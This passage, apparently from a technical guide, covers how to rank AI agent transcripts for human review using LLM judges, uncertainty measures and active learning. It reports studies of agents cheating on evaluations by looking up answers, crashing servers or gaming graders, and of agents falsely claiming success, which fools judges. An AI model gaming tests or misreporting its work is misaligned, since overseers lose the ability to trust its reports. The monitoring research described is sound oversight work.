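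The hypothetical company should not expect the same gain. Failures made up 37% of the random sample, compared with about 2% of the company's pool, and a transcript can be informative without containing a failure. The customers were also simulated with language models. Chen and colleagues warn that simulated customers may show disengagement and satisfaction, two of the seven signals, less often than real ones.

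### Clustering for novelty

Rules find only the problems that someone thought to write a rule for, so a team can use clustering to look for unexpected ones. An embedding model turns each transcript into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings, and an algorithm groups transcripts whose lists are close together. The priority score can be a transcript's distance from the nearest group, or it can be higher for transcripts in small groups. A team can also compare two sets of transcripts, such as those from before and after a model update, and read examples of behaviour that is much more common in one set. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents an open-source tool for discovering agent behaviour without a list of faults to search for.

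Novelty is only loosely related to failure. A customer who asks to fly with a cello produces an unusual transcript that may contain no mistake. A fault that affects thousands of customers produces a large group of similar transcripts, which look ordinary. Small factual errors also barely change a transcript's embedding, so the transcript with the refund of $24 instead of $240 would sit among thousands with correct refunds.

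Naagarajan and Streif tested a related score, the distance between a run's text and the text of successful runs. Its AUROC was 0.551, little better than guessing. On an earlier set of runs, in which GPT-4o played the customer, it had reached 0.805, but it fell to 0.547 when they replaced GPT-4o with an open model and kept the agent's settings the same. A text-based score that works in a simulation may therefore work because of the model that plays the customer.

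Distances based on the agent's internal activations, the numbers inside the network as it chooses its next step, did better, with an AUROC of 0.787. But a company that rents its model from a developer usually can't access them. Even with this score, most flagged transcripts would not be failures when failures are rare. Naagarajan and Streif calculate that, with a threshold that flags 10% of good runs, 25% of flagged runs would be failures if 5% of all runs failed, and 6% if 1% did. At the company's failure rate, about 11% would be failures, or some 1,250 of 11,000 flagged transcripts. That is far too inaccurate for automatic verdicts, but reviewers reading flagged transcripts would still find nearly six times as many failures as they would by reading the same number at random.

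### Building and checking a judge

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) worked with Meridian Labs to build Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for running judges over thousands of transcripts. It can also import logs of live systems from tools such as LangSmith, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*.

Dubois and colleagues set out seven steps for using it:

1. Decide what the analysis is for.
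2. Put the transcripts into a searchable database and remove incomplete ones.
3. Read some of them.
4. Narrow the question to signs that a transcript can show.
5. Write the judge's instructions and rubric.
6. Compare its labels with human labels.
7. Use the results, either to act on individual cases or for statistics.

Their worked example is a judge for refusals in a cybersecurity test. After the keyword search failed, they wrote a rubric with four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal (the agent avoids the task without saying so) and critical refusal (the agent never attempts the task). They tried the judge on ten transcripts and then on ten more. The judge sometimes continued the cybersecurity task instead of grading, so they changed the prompt. In Scout, the judge also has to explain each label and cite message numbers, so a person can check the label quickly.

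For step six, Dubois and colleagues recommend choosing transcripts from every rubric category and every level of confidence. If the judge reports only positive cases, people should also check some transcripts it did not flag. Ideally, they label the transcripts without seeing the judge's output.

In the refusal example, a check on 400 samples gave an F1 score of 0.998 for whether the agent refused. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) with recall (the share of real cases that the judge flags), and its maximum is 1. The four-way labels were 99.0% correct. Refusals are an easy case because they are fairly objective, so one researcher supplied the human labels. A judge for "serious omissions" would have to be checked against reviewers who disagree with each other. Checking the refusal results still exposed a gap in the rubric, which didn't cover agents that gave up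 by claiming the puzzle was unsolvable. The researchers added this behaviour to the definition of an indirect refusal.

A judge can also fail because it lacks information. Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner* explains that, by default, Scout removes system messages, which hold the operator's standing instructions, before it passes a transcript to the judge. If the company keeps its refund rules in those messages, the judge cannot tell whether a refund broke the rules unless the company restores the messages or copies the rules into the rubric.

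### How CAISI searched for cheating

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, had too many old test transcripts to read by hand, so it used several automated judges to find cheating in them. Hamin and Edelman, who led the write-up, define cheating as solving a task in a way that undermines what the test is meant to measure.

In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, three models received the same transcript, original score, intended solution and rubric with examples of what did and did not count. Each returned its findings with a reason, message numbers and a confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI averaged the confidence scores and treated an average of 5 or more as a detection.

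CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with "overzealous" judges, such as ones told to flag every internet search. People can read the false alarms and tighten the rubric, but they can't correct misses they never see. CAISI's staff also looked for transcripts where the judges disagreed and used them to clarify the rules. Giving the judges the intended solution made them much more reliable, because they had been flagging legitimate ways of solving the puzzles.

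The search found that GPT-5 had downloaded published walkthroughs of hacking puzzles. GPT-4o, whose task was to exploit a particular software flaw, had flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding. The rates of successful cheating were mostly low:

| Test | Kind of cheating | Share of transcripts, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Looking up answers online | 0.3% |
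| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Looking up newer code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Gaming the automatic grader | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (software flaws) | Gaming the automatic grader | 4.80% |

Automated search was useful here because a small random sample would probably have missed the rarer kinds. CAISI had people confirm every successful case it reported, but warns that the automated judges may have missed others, so the reported rates are minimums.

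In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI went further in estimating what its own judge missed. Staff ran the judge on examples of cheating that people had found by hand. The resulting miss rate covers only the kinds of cheating that people had noticed, which may be easier to detect than the rest. AISI also asked the tested models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models did not consistently acknowledge cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time, so a company should not rely on an agent's own report as a priority score.

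### Getting an uncertainty value from a judge

A bare label sorts the pool into only two heaps. To find the transcripts on which the judge is most likely to be wrong, the team needs a measure of its uncertainty, and there are four common ways to get one:

| Method | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Ask the judge for a probability | "70% likely to be a failure" |
| Token probabilities | Read the probability that the model assigned to the word "failure" when it wrote its verdict | 0.98 |
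| Repeated runs | Run the same judge several times, with some randomness | "Failure" in 3 runs out of 10 |
| Disagreement between models | Give the same rubric to different models | "Failure" from 2 models out of 5 |

A judge's scores are calibrated if about 70% of the transcripts it scores at 70% are failures. They rank well if the judge's errors are concentrated among the transcripts it is least certain about. Good ranking is enough for deciding what order to read transcripts in, but forecasting how many failures reviewers will find requires calibration.

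*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared a judge's stated probabilities with its token probabilities on 490 pairs of answers. The stated probabilities were better calibrated, with an average error of 0.12. The average error for token probabilities was 0.27, mostly because they bunched near zero and one. But the stated probabilities were still poor in places. In one group of pairs, the judge gave answer A an average 69% chance of being better, but A was better only 46% of the time.

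Token probabilities can be almost useless for finding errors. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), models judged whether passages were relevant to a search. On yes-or-no labels, every model's average confidence was above 95% both when it was wrong and when it was right.

Repeated runs show how stable a judge's verdict is, not whether it is correct. If a judge overlooks the refund amount every time, all ten runs will give the same wrong label. Dubois and colleagues recommend repeating runs to check consistency, but they list how much results vary between runs among the field's open questions.

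A team with access to the judge's internal activations can also train a linear probe, a simple statistical model, to predict from them whether a verdict is correct, as *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) does. The probe needs verdicts that somebody has already checked, so training it requires some of the reviewing it is meant to reduce.

Using different models as judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Ba and colleagues tested how well several measures identified the errors of judge panels on five benchmarks. The average AUROC was 0.63 for the split in the votes and 0.67 for the average of the judges' token probabilities. Their own measure reached 0.70. Where the data allow, it also includes how much swapping the order of the answers or rewording the rubric changes the judges' probabilities.

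On the benchmark of chatbot answers, the majority vote of 17 judges was wrong 34% of the time. The error rate was 25% in the half of the items where the judges agreed most, and 20% in the half that Ba and colleagues' measure rated safest. In one case, every judge chose the wrong answer, but their probabilities were unusually sensitive to the order of the answers. The team can run a similar check by rewording its rubric and reading the transcripts whose labels change.

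Models also tend to share their most confident mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested language models on 84 items that a decision model, a cheaper and faster alternative to a language-model judge, had confidently gotten wrong. The language models repeated 96.0% of the errors, compared with the 50.3% expected from how often they gave the same wrong answers elsewhere. Human raters had split on many of these items, so some of the errors may not be clear-cut, but the repetition also occurred where raters were unanimous.

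A team can correct a judge's overconfidence by comparing its scores with human labels, but a correction fitted on one task may not work on another. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) points out that earlier studies had not tested whether it does. The company should therefore check its judge separately on refunds and booking changes.

### Fluent transcripts that are wrong

The $24 refund is hard for all of these methods to catch. The payment tool returned no error and the agent did not retry, so the rules don't flag it. The customer said thanks, and the text resembles thousands of correct refunds. A judge can see the amount, but it also sees a confident closing message saying the full refund is on its way.

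Advani calls a run a "false success" when the agent claims to have completed the task but the database shows that it didn't. He studied 1,730 failed runs on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and classified 36% of them as false successes. The share was close to half in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions.

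Advani tried five judges with five kinds of prompt, and scored them by their stated confidence. The best AUROC for telling false successes from real ones was 0.64, from a judge that saw the transcript without the agent's closing message. The same judge scored 0.63 when given the full task specification and the complete transcript. Three judges that he examined more closely gave more favourable scores to transcripts with confident claims of completion, whether or not the agent had succeeded. Zhong and colleagues report that judges failed to flag an agent's misconduct when the agent gave a sophisticated justification. Advani's five judges all date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better, but the company should test them on its own transcripts before relying on them.

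A much simpler method, a classifier trained on word patterns in labelled failures, did better in Advani's test, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. He reports that when each flagged 10% of transcripts, the classifier found 72% of false successes and the best judge found 13%. This comparison exaggerates the gap. His precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of transcripts in the classifier's test but about 45% in the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of transcripts can find only 22% of the false successes. The AUROC figures are a fairer comparison because they do not depend on how common false successes are.

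The classifier also needs training examples from the domain where it will be used. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its AUROC fell below 0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised it to between 0.79 and 0.83. The company could collect that many failures by reviewing flagged transcripts for a week or two, but they would be failures its current judge already flags.

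For the refund, a program can compare the amount the agent promised with the amount in the payment system and flag every mismatch, so the company doesn't have to guess from the text. This works only where an independent record exists and someone has thought to compare it. No database will show, for example, which of two bookings a customer meant by "the earlier flight".

*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes eight weeks of silent failures in a live agent system. Thousands of tests and hundreds of automated checks prevented no new kinds of incident, although they stopped 87% from recurring. The best detector was a person reading the system's output. To catch failures this way at the hypothetical company, reviewers need to open some transcripts with low priority scores. The 95,000 transcripts that the judge did not flag contain 475 failures, so a random sample of 100 has only a 39%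 chance of including at least one.

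## Ranking transcripts by uncertainty and expected information gain

If a judge gives every transcript a probability of failure, the team can rank the transcripts by how much the judge would learn from a reviewer's label. This is a form of active learning, in which a program picks items for people to label, a model learns from the labels, and the program picks again. The simplest rankings use only the judge's probabilities. Better ones also account for whether a label could resolve the judge's uncertainty.

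### Uncertainty sampling

Uncertainty sampling sends reviewers the transcripts on which the judge is least sure, by one of three common scores. Least confidence is one minus the probability of the most likely label. The margin is the gap between the two most likely labels, and a small gap means more doubt. Entropy uses the probabilities of all the labels:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p.

Its unit is the bit. Entropy is 0 when the judge is certain and 1 bit when two labels are equally likely.

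For a pass-or-fail label, all three scores produce the same order, with the transcripts closest to 50% at the top. They can differ when the rubric has more labels, such as "none, partial, critical":

| Transcript | None | Partial | Critical | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1.07 bits |
| Second | 46% | 44% | 10% | 0.54 | 0.02 | 1.37 bits |
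| Third | 48% | 26% | 26% | 0.52 | 0.22 | 1.52 bits |

The margin puts the first transcript at the top, least confidence the second, and entropy the third.

Suppose the hypothetical company's judge gave each transcript its group's failure rate as its probability of failure, 30% for flagged transcripts and 0.5% for unflagged ones. A flagged transcript would then have an entropy of 0.88 bits and an unflagged one 0.05 bits. Ranking by entropy would send all 300 reviews to flagged transcripts, and the team would find none of the 475 failures that the judge missed.

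### Query by committee

Query by committee replaces the single judge with several versions of it that all fit the labels collected so far. Each version votes on each transcript, and reviewers read the ones with the most evenly split votes. The committee consists of models, so a split vote doesn't directly measure whether reviewers would disagree.

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) point out in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* that counting votes discards each version's confidence. If five versions give a label a 51% probability and five give it 49%, the vote splits as evenly as it would at 95% and 5%, even though the versions barely disagree in the first case.

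### Expected information gain

In transcript A from the company's pool, the $60 booking change, the agent stated the price and made the change in the same step. Half of the plausible versions of the judge interpret "confirm the price" as "get the customer's agreement" and assign a 95% chance of failure. The other half interpret it as "state the price" and assign a 5% chance. In transcript B, a customer with two bookings asks about "the earlier flight", and every version assigns a 50% chance of failure.

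The average prediction is 50% for both, so entropy ties them at 1 bit. But a label on A would help to show which half of the versions is right, and a label on B would not. Expected information gain measures this difference. It is the average reduction in uncertainty about a chosen unknown that one more label would bring:

gain = H(unknown) − average H(unknown after the label).

The unknown here is which half of the versions is right. Before the review, each half has a 50% probability of being right, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the stricter half is right rises to 95% if the reviewer fails A and falls to 5% if the reviewer passes it. Either result leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty, so the expected gain is 0.71 bits. On B, the two halves predicted each label equally well, so their probabilities stay at 50% and the gain is zero.

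For a judge with millions of parameters, the team could not calculate the uncertainty about all of them before and after every possible label. Houlsby and colleagues avoid this by using a symmetry: a label carries as much information about the parameters as the parameters carry about the label. The same gain is therefore

gain = H(average prediction) − average H(individual prediction).

For A, the average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit and the individual predictions of 95% and 5% each have 0.29 bits, so the gain is again 0.71 bits. For B, the average and individual predictions all have an entropy of 1 bit, so the gain is zero. Houlsby and colleagues named this score BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. It can be computed from each version's prediction for the transcript alone, without retraining for each possible label.

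A company that trains its own judge can create the versions by switching off random parts of the network on each run. A company that rents a judge can vary the instructions or worked examples instead, though this is a rougher method. It should collect a probability from each version rather than a verdict, because ten verdicts would split about evenly on both A and B. The calculation also assumes that the judge will learn from the label. A label has no effect on a rented judge until somebody changes the judge's instructions, examples or rubric.

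### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

More labels would remove most of the doubt about A by bringing the versions into agreement. No number of labels would reduce the doubt about B for someone who sees only the transcript. Researchers often call reducible uncertainty "epistemic" and irreducible uncertainty "aleatoric".

Plain entropy mixes uncertainty that more labels could reduce with noise in the labels themselves. Houlsby and colleagues found that both entropy and query by committee did poorly on an artificial dataset with a block of randomly labelled points along the boundary between two classes. On many real datasets, entropy did as well as BALD, which they took as a sign that those datasets contained little noise. A pool of transcripts on which experts often disagree is more like the artificial dataset.

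BALD is only an estimate of reducible uncertainty, because it relies on the model's own predictions of what the labels will be. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) tested it on simple models with known exact answers. With little data, BALD estimated poorly how much a prediction's uncertainty would eventually fall, but it was better at estimating how much the next label would reduce uncertainty about the parameters. This may explain why BALD beat entropy at choosing what to label in the paper's comparisons, even though entropy was often closer to the eventual reduction.

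### When the reviewer's label may be wrong

The gain of 0.71 bits assumes that the reviewer always gives the correct label. If the reviewer is wrong 20% of the time, the stricter half of the versions predicts a "failure" label with probability 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2, or 77%, and the other half predicts one with probability 23%. The average is still 50%, but each prediction now has an entropy of 0.78 bits, so the gain from reviewing A falls to 0.22 bits, less than a third of the original gain.

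Reviewers make more errors on some transcripts than on others. If their error rate were the same on every transcript, all the gains would shrink, but the ranking would often stay the same. Suppose transcript C contains a refund to the wrong card, which a reviewer can check in one line of a tool result. Half of the judge's versions give C an 85% chance of failure and half give it 15%. The team assumes a 10% error rate on every transcript, but reviewers choose a different label from the one the company intended 30% of the time on A, whose rule can be read two ways, and 2% of the time on C.

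| Transcript | Gain if the error rate is 10% | Actual error rate | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the price confirmation | 0.42 bits | 30% | 0.10 bits |
| C, the wrong card | 0.24 bits | 2% | 0.36 bits |

The team would rank A first, although C's label would give the judge more than three times as much information. It would also give A's label too much weight, putting the probability of the stricter reading at 86% after a "failure" label when the reviewer's real error rate justifies only 68%. If an overlap set contains enough cases, the team can use it to estimate reviewer error separately for each rule.

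Atighehchian, Branchaud-Charron and Lacoste (2020), in *Bayesian active learning for production, a systematic study and a reusable library*, tested the effect of wrong labels on a model that sorts small photographs into ten categories. They shuffled some of the labels at random and measured the model's log loss, a penalty for giving the true label a low probability. Lower values are better:

| Labels used | Share shuffled | BALD | Entropy | Random |
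|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | None | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 5,000 | 10% | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| 20,000 | None | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| 20,000 | 10% | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.54 |

BALD led early on when the labels were accurate. When 10% of the labels were shuffled, it started out no better than random choice, and entropy outperformed it throughout. Both methods still beat random choice by the time 20,000 labels had been collected, but the company's team would need more than a year to produce that many.

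*BFBrain* (2023), a study of a physics problem, found that BALD worked better than other methods when the automatic labeller was error-prone. BALD tended to choose points away from the boundary between the two labels, where the labeller was more reliable, and the model often became more accurate than its labeller. BALD had no advantage when the labeller was nearly perfect. It can therefore avoid errors that cluster where every version of the model is unsure, but not errors scattered across the cases on which the versions disagree.

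Consistent labelling errors are a further danger. *Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreements* (2021) describes a test on handwritten digits in which thousands of images were labelled as the next digit up, such as a 3 as a 4. BALD tended to select these images because their labels changed the model so much. If one reviewer systematically misreads a rule, BALD may favour the transcripts where that reviewer's errors harm the model most.

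### What the information is about

The BALD score measures how much a label is expected to reveal about the judge's parameters, but the company cares about the judge's future verdicts. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which a series of labels yields unlimited information about a model's parameters but almost none about the predictions that matter. Instead, it proposes expected predictive information gain (EPIG), which measures how much a label is expected to reduce uncertainty about the label of a randomly chosen target item. For the company, the targets would be ordinary transcripts from the pool.

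The failure rate is a third possible unknown. Suppose three transcripts each split the judge's versions 95% to 5%, so each offers 0.71 bits about the parameters:

- Transcript A raises the question of what "confirm" means, which affects 400 transcripts in the week's pool.
- A transcript about flying with a cello depends on a rule that affects only four.
- A transcript about a refund as store credit separates two theories. Half of the versions would fail 400 refunds paid as store credit and pass 400 paid to a card. The other half would do the reverse.

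A label on A gives 0.55 bits of information about the label of another transcript that raises the same question, and nothing about the rest. Only 0.4% of the pool raises it, so the average for a random transcript is 0.0022 bits. The same calculation for the other two gives:

| Transcript | Information about the parameters | Information about a random transcript's label | Gap between the failure rates the versions predict |
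|---|---|---|---|
| A, the price confirmation | 0.71 bits | 0.0022 bits | 0.36 percentage points |
| Cello | 0.71 bits | 0.00002 bits | 0.004 percentage points |
| Store credit | 0.71 bits | 0.0044 bits | None |

BALD ranks the three transcripts equally. EPIG ranks the store-credit transcript first because its label would correct the judge on 800 others. That label would not help estimate the failure rate, since both theories predict the same number of failures. Transcript A is the best choice for estimating that rate.

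The last column is in percentage points because bits would mislead. A label that settles whether the rate is 1.975% or 1.979% could provide as many bits as one that settles whether it is 1% or 3%. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* explains that the right measure of uncertainty depends on how errors are penalized. The measure is variance if the penalty grows with the square of the error, and entropy if a forecaster is penalized by log loss.

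Bickford Smith and colleagues compared the methods on an artificial problem with a pool of 100,000 items and a limit of 50 labels, repeating the experiment 100 times. BALD did far worse than random choice on this large pool, while EPIG did well. In another test, the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, but the pool contained all ten digits. EPIG had its clearest advantage there, and it still did well when its targets were random items from the pool. On three other datasets, it matched or beat BALD. EPIG takes more computing than BALD, but a team limited to 300 reviews a week can probably spare computing more easily than reviews.

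The closest evidence on the failure rate comes from active testing, which selects items to label in order to measure a model's performance rather than improve it. *Select, Label, Evaluate* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2026) compared eight strategies on 18 language datasets. No strategy was consistently best, and the leading ones, including random choice, differed little. The paper reports saving up to 95% of labels compared with labelling the entire test set, which is little evidence of an advantage over a random sample. Keeping the estimates unbiased also required dividing each result by its selection probability, so that items more likely to be chosen counted for less.

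### Near-duplicates in a batch

The team assigns many reviews before the judge learns from any of them. If it takes the 300 transcripts with the highest BALD scores, reviewing each one may resolve the same uncertainty as reviewing A. Their scores would then add up to 214 bits, but there was only 1 bit of uncertainty about which half of the versions was right. The first label provides 0.71 bits, and the second adds 0.17. Reviewing near-copies therefore wastes most of the budget here, although it helped in the search for failures, where one confirmed failure pointed to another.

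*BatchBALD* (Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal, 2019) scores the batch as a whole. It picks the transcript with the highest gain, then repeatedly picks the one that would add the most information to those already chosen, until the batch is full. The paper proves that this method obtains at least 63% of the information in the best possible batch, which would take far too long to find.

One test of the batch-aware version of BALD used a collection of handwritten digits, with each image copied twice and slight noise added. With batches of ten, ordinary BALD did worse than random choice, while the batch-aware version did well. On the original collection, the model typically needed 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy with the batch-aware version and 250 with ordinary BALD.

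A simpler remedy is to use smaller batches. Atighehchian and colleagues found that, with 5,000 labels, BALD's log loss was 0.59 with batches of 50 and 0.77 with batches of 2,000, compared with 0.71 for random choice. The company's three reviewers complete about 60 reviews a day, so the team could re-rank the pool every night instead of once a week. It could also group similar transcripts and limit how many come from each group. *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) describes a coding agent that similarly picks examples from clusters of transcripts and, after each new label, looks for similar cases or different failures.

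### Rare labels

BALD failed badly in a May 2026 experiment on labelling emotions. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, used Reddit comments that people had sorted into 28 categories, with three to five annotators per comment. Some categories were far rarer than others: the training data contained 14,219 neutral comments and only 77 expressing grief. The model had 30 plausible versions of its final layer, whose disagreements supplied the BALD scores. Inoshita and Ueno bought 500 labels in each of 20 rounds and ran every method three times. These were the final accuracies:

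| Method | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| BALD | 29.7% | 8.4% | 20.1% |
| Entropy | 46.1% | 45.7% | 45.7% |
| Random | 45.6% | 45.3% | 45.4% |

Neutral comments made up about a third of the training data, so a program that labeled every comment neutral would probably have beaten BALD in all three runs.

Inoshita and Ueno attribute BALD's problems to its focus on rare emotions and its lack of any mechanism to keep batches varied. This is plausible, but they do not report how many comments BALD chose for each emotion. The five rarest emotions together had only about 800 training examples, so they made up at most about 8% of the 10,000 labels. Something else probably contributed, such as near-duplicates or comments that nobody could classify.

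BALD can work well even when some categories are rare. Atighehchian and colleagues tested it on traffic images, half of which showed cars. It improved the model's recognition of bicycles and one rare type of truck much faster than random choice did, without making the model noticeably worse at recognising cars. But Kirsch and colleagues warn that neither BALD nor their batch version works well when some categories will be much more common than others in use, because both methods select examples to teach the model about every category, regardless of how common it is. Since the failure rate is 2%, the company should compare any such ranking with random choice before relying on it.

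### Odd outliers

BALD tends to select strange transcripts, and a large pool contains more of them than a small one. Kirsch, Rainforth and Gal (2021) explain in *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* that a model's versions disagree most about items unlike anything in the training data. As the pool grows, its most extreme items become more extreme, so adding transcripts can make BALD's choices worse. A label on the cello booking, for example, would provide plenty of information about a question that hardly ever arises.

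Outliers can also come in groups. In *Mind Your Outliers!* (2021), Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues tested eight active-learning methods, including least confidence, entropy and BALD, with five models that answer questions about pictures. None reliably beat random choice on any of four datasets. The methods kept choosing questions that the models could not learn to answer. Some required reading text in the picture or knowing facts not shown in it, and others had several correct answers. Removing such questions from the pool made active learning more efficient.

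The company would have the same problem if some verdicts depended on a payment record that the judge could not see. The judge would stay uncertain about those transcripts no matter how many labels it received. A reviewer who read a few of them might notice that the record was missing, and finding that out would be more useful than the labels. The team should then give the judge the record, or leave these transcripts out of the ranking until it can.

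Filtering out every unusual transcript would be a mistake. Bickford Smith and colleagues point out that an atypical item can share features with typical ones, so its label may still be informative. For example, a strange booking might show a common error most clearly.

### Overconfident judges

Overconfidence can distort the expected gain in either direction. Suppose half the committee gives transcript A a 95% chance of failure and the other half gives it 5%, but their evidence justifies 70% and 30%. The calculated gain is 0.71 bits, but the real gain is 0.12 bits.

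If every version is confidently wrong in the same way, the expected information gain is zero. Suppose they all fail to detect the $24 refund and give that transcript a 1% chance of failure. Its entropy is 0.08 bits and its BALD score is zero. The transcript will stay near the bottom of both rankings, even though labeling it would correct a serious mistake.

Atighehchian and colleagues also found that BALD performs worse when the model is trained for too little or too much time, and that too little does more harm. A team that retrains its judge every night should check that the new version still performs well on labelled transcripts before using it to choose the next transcripts to review.

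Husain and Shankar recommend including some random transcripts in every batch, because a model used to find failures favours the kinds it already recognises. Random selection can also pick transcripts where the judge's uncertainty is low.

### Ranking by expected harm

Uncertainty sampling can rank a trivial issue above a serious one. Suppose an agent told a passenger with a severe nut allergy that the meals on board were free of nuts, and the judge gives a 5% chance that this was wrong and could cause serious injury. In another transcript, the judge gives a 50% chance that the agent's tone was rude. The entropy is 0.29 bits for the first transcript and 1 bit for the second, so uncertainty sampling would rank the second higher.

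A harm ranking multiplies the probability of each failure by its severity. If the company considers the injury 10,000 times as bad as the rudeness, the allergy scores 500 and the tone scores 0.5. This ranking depends heavily on the accuracy of small probabilities. If the true chance of injury is 0.5% rather than 5%, the allergy score falls to 50.

Reading a transcript prevents harm only if it changes what the company does. Suppose the company values the harm from the injury at $100,000 and can prevent it by moving the passenger to another airline for $1,000. Without a review, it should move the passenger, since a 5% chance of injury makes the expected loss from doing nothing $5,000. With a correct review, it would pay the $1,000 only in the 5% of cases that require it, or $50 on average, so the review saves $950. If an apology voucher costs $10 and leaving an offended customer alone costs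 $15, reviewing the rude message saves only $2.50.

The same reasoning can show that a review is unnecessary. If a $5 phone call would protect the passenger, the company should call immediately, because waiting for a reviewer could save at most $5 and might lead to the injury. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* generalizes this calculation by defining the value of new data as the expected reduction in the loss from the best available action. Entropy is one of many special cases of that loss.

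Any dollar value for an injury is crude, so a company may prefer to have reviewers read every transcript above a fixed chance of serious harm. These reviews would need a separate share of the budget, because many would do little to improve the judge, and a transcript that would improve it a lot might involve no harm.

### Ranking by reading time

The company counts its budget as 300 reviews because the average review takes 24 minutes. If reading times vary widely, it should treat the budget as 7,200 minutes and rank transcripts by gain per minute. A transcript that takes an hour to read and provides 0.71 bits yields 0.012 bits a minute, while one that takes 12 minutes and provides 0.30 bits yields 0.025. A reviewer could read five of the shorter transcripts in an hour and gain up to 1.5 bits, if they don't all answer the same question.

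Skimming can yield less information per minute than a full reading because mistakes can cancel out the time saved. Suppose a full reading of transcript A takes 30 minutes and always gives the right label, while a 15-minute skim is wrong 20% of the time. The skim provides 0.015 bits a minute and the full reading 0.024. *Active Learning with Weak Supervision for Gaussian Processes* (2022) reports a similar result from experiments in which a program could choose how precise each label would be. When the least precise labels were no better than a coin flip and used a tenth as much of the budget as perfect ones, both of the information-based methods tested always chose the most precise labels. Skimming could still be worthwhile if it reduced accuracy less, so the team should time its reviewers and measure their errors at both speeds.

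Ranking by gain per minute also pushes long transcripts down the list. In the τ-bench airline tests, failed runs tended to be longer than successful ones. A team that always favoured short transcripts could therefore miss many failures and leave the judge weakest on the longest runs. The company can avoid this by reserving some of the 7,200 minutes for long transcripts and ranking them only against each other.

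## When to pay for a second or third reviewer

With 300 reviews a week, the hypothetical company can cover 300 transcripts once, 150 twice or 100 three times. A second review may catch a mistake or show that a rule can be read two ways, but it leaves another transcript unreviewed.

### The arithmetic of a fixed budget

Suppose the team wants to estimate the failure rate among disputed refunds, where reviewers label 20% of transcripts as failures on average. The team can do B reviews and assigns K of them to each randomly drawn transcript, so it reads B/K transcripts. Each label is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and the estimate is the average of all B labels.

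Two kinds of variation make this average uncertain. The variance between transcripts measures how much the share of reviewers who would call a transcript a failure differs from one transcript to the next. The variance within a transcript measures how much individual labels scatter around that share. Averaging K labels on one transcript shrinks only the second kind:

variance for one transcript = between + within / K.

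Averaging over B/K transcripts then divides the whole sum by B/K:

variance of the estimate = (between + within / K) / (B / K) = (K × between + within) / B.

Raising K increases the first term and leaves the second unchanged, so the estimate is most precise at K = 1. Reviewing a new transcript helps average out both kinds of variation, while reviewing the same transcript again helps with only one.

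For the disputed refunds, let the variance be 0.10 between transcripts and 0.06 within them. The sum, 0.16, is the variance of a yes-or-no label that is "failure" 20% of the time, and a within-transcript variance of 0.06 means that two reviewers would disagree on 12% of these transcripts. With B = 300, the results are:

| Reviews per transcript (K) | Transcripts read | Variance of the estimate | Standard error |
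|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.16 / 300 | 2.3 percentage points |
| 2 | 150 | 0.26 / 300 | 2.9 percentage points |
| 3 | 100 | 0.36 / 300 | 3.5 percentage points |

With three reviews per transcript, the team would need 675 reviews to match the precision of 300 single ones.

The formula includes only the time spent reviewing. If someone must first collect payment records and remove personal details, each new transcript also takes time to prepare. In this example, two reviews per transcript are better once preparation takes more than 3.3 times as long as a review, or 80 minutes for a 24-minute review.

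The formula also assumes that reviewers' errors are independent. If reviewers miss the same problems, for example because none of them open the tool results, repeat readings are worth even less than the formula implies. A reviewer's tendency to grade harshly or leniently also breaks the assumption, because it does not average out as that reviewer reads more transcripts.

A precise label can still be wrong. If every reviewer misses the same 20% of failures, the average label will miss them too, whatever the value of K. A majority vote can correct mistakes that reviewers make independently, which is the main argument for repeated reviews.

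### Why some studies favour one label and others more than ten

*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) compares single labels with majority votes for finding the better of two classifiers, such as two versions of a judge. It proves that, with a large enough budget, collecting one label per item gives the best chance of choosing correctly.

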